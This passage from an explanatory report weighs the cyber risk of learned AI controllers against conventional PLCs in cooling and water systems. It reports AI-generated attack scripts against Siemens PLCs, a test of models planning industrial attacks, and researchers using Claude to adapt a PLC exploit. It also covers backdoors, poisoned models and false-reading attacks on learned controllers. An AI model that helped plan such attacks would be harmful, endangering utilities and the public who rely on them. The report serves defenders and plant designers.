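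The attacks on water utilities that summer needed even less knowledge of the plant. Attackers locked operators out by changing the passwords and network addresses of exposed PLCs. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* reports incidents in at least a dozen states, including more than 30 affected community systems in Minnesota alone. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. There was no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water.

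Locking the owner out of a learned controller would often do less harm than locking them out of the PLC. If the PLC detects that new commands have stopped arriving, it can switch to its fallback, as it could in the systems from Google and from Luo and colleagues. If the PLC itself is locked, the plant may have only manual control.

Many learned controllers can also choose setpoints only within a fixed range, so taking one over gives an attacker less control than taking over the PLC. An attack through false readings or a backdoor gives even less control, and may require a copy of the policy, a simulator or influence over training. An attacker who wants visible damage has easier options. Even sophisticated attacks such as Stuxnet and Triton targeted conventional controllers.

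This argument is strong for setpoint controllers like BCOOLER but weaker where the policy moves actuators itself. In the Chinese server rooms, the learned policy replaced PID control of the fans and valves, so the comparison there is partly between two controllers, and the measured differences in sensitivity to false readings matter more. The argument also assumes that the attacker can reach the PLC. For an attacker who can reach only a room sensor, a data archive or a vendor's training computer, the learned controller may be the only way to influence the equipment.

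### AI models as attackers' assistants

AI is also making conventional controllers easier to attack. The NSA, CISA and FBI warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against a widely used family of PLCs. The scripts could read and change the PLCs' memory and logic, and the targeted models included safety controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption.

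*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested ten unnamed models. Each received information about an industrial target and had to work out the steps of an attack. Three models produced successful plans in about 90 percent of attempts, while the best American model with downloadable weights did so in 5.2 percent. The test measured only planning, so it does not show how often the plans would have worked on real equipment.

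Forescout, another security company, did use real equipment. Its researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt a known attack on one PLC model to a related model. Claude succeeded, but only after the researchers steered it away from several dead ends. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74. Once past the main obstacle, Claude produced two working variants in 12 minutes. A later attempt to extend the attack destroyed the PLC.

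Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and that attackers still have easier options. But the successful attempt used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so current models can probably do more than this result shows. Experts quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) think AI has reduced the time and expertise intruders need, but has not fundamentally changed how they break in.

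As PLCs become easier to attack, the extra risk from a learned controller becomes smaller by comparison, but the plant as a whole becomes less safe. The same assistance might also make learned controllers easier to attack, for example by helping an intruder build a simulator of the plant. None of these three tests and warnings covered that possibility.

### The incident record for learned controllers

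The US advisories on PLC attacks, Dragos's summary and Lee's article identify no attacks on deployed learned controllers. The experiments on false readings, backdoors and poisoned models described earlier all took place in simulations, laboratories or test spaces.

The closest case to an attack on a learned controller is a December 2025 attack on Polish energy infrastructure. Dragos attributes it to a group called ELECTRUM and describes it as the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources such as wind and solar farms. Lee points out that the renewable-energy management systems it hit are the kind of infrastructure that companies are using AI to optimise. But neither Lee nor Dragos reports that a learned controller was running any of these systems, or that the attackers exploited one.

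This record is weak evidence of safety because the advisories cover PLCs rather than learned controllers, and few learned controllers act directly on equipment. An attack could also go unrecognised. According to Dragos, 30 percent of its incident-response cases began with operational problems that the owners could not explain, and 82 percent of organisations had no clear criteria for when such a problem should prompt a security investigation. If false readings caused a learned controller to waste energy or wear out a compressor, it would look much like a controller that needed retraining.

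### How design changes the answer

Suppose an intruder takes over the vendor's cloud, and the invented hall again starts at 26 °C with a load of 10 units. The worst outcome depends on what the PLC will accept from the cloud.

| Design | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Advisory: an operator enters every command | No change unless the operator accepts a bad recommendation |
| Active: the cloud chooses a temperature setpoint, which the PLC keeps between 24 and 28 °C | The hall settles at 28 °C |
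| Active: the cloud sends cooling commands, and the PLC switches to its fallback at 28.8 °C | The hall peaks just below 32 °C |
| As above, but the cloud can also change the switching temperature | The hall passes 32 °C after six minutes |

Even if an intruder can only raise the setpoint within its limits, a warmer hall leaves less time to react if cooling fails, so the intruder could follow with a second attack. Design also affected the damage in the water attacks on conventional equipment. The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

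A controller that runs on a computer inside the plant does not need a permanent link to the vendor, but the vendor still has influence over it because its weights and updates come from outside. If the controller uses weather forecasts or electricity prices, it also still needs an incoming data feed. The owner can at least check each update before installing it and keep the controller running when the outside link is down.

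A frozen controller, which doesn't learn after deployment, returns to normal commands soon after staff fix a falsified sensor. One that retrained in the meantime may have learned from the false readings. But a stolen copy of a frozen policy stays accurate, so an attacker can search it for weaknesses for as long as they like, while a copy of a policy that retrains daily gradually goes out of date.

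The last two rows of the table differ only in whether commands and limits travel over the same connection. Many PLCs have a key switch, like the one on the controllers that Triton infected, that can keep commands and limits separate. The FBI and EPA advise owners to leave it in the "run" position, which locks the program, after checking that the right program is loaded. The PLC must still accept new setpoints while it runs, so the limits on those setpoints have to be part of the locked program. If they are stored as ordinary values that the learned controller can overwrite, an intruder in the vendor's cloud can change them without anyone touching the switch.
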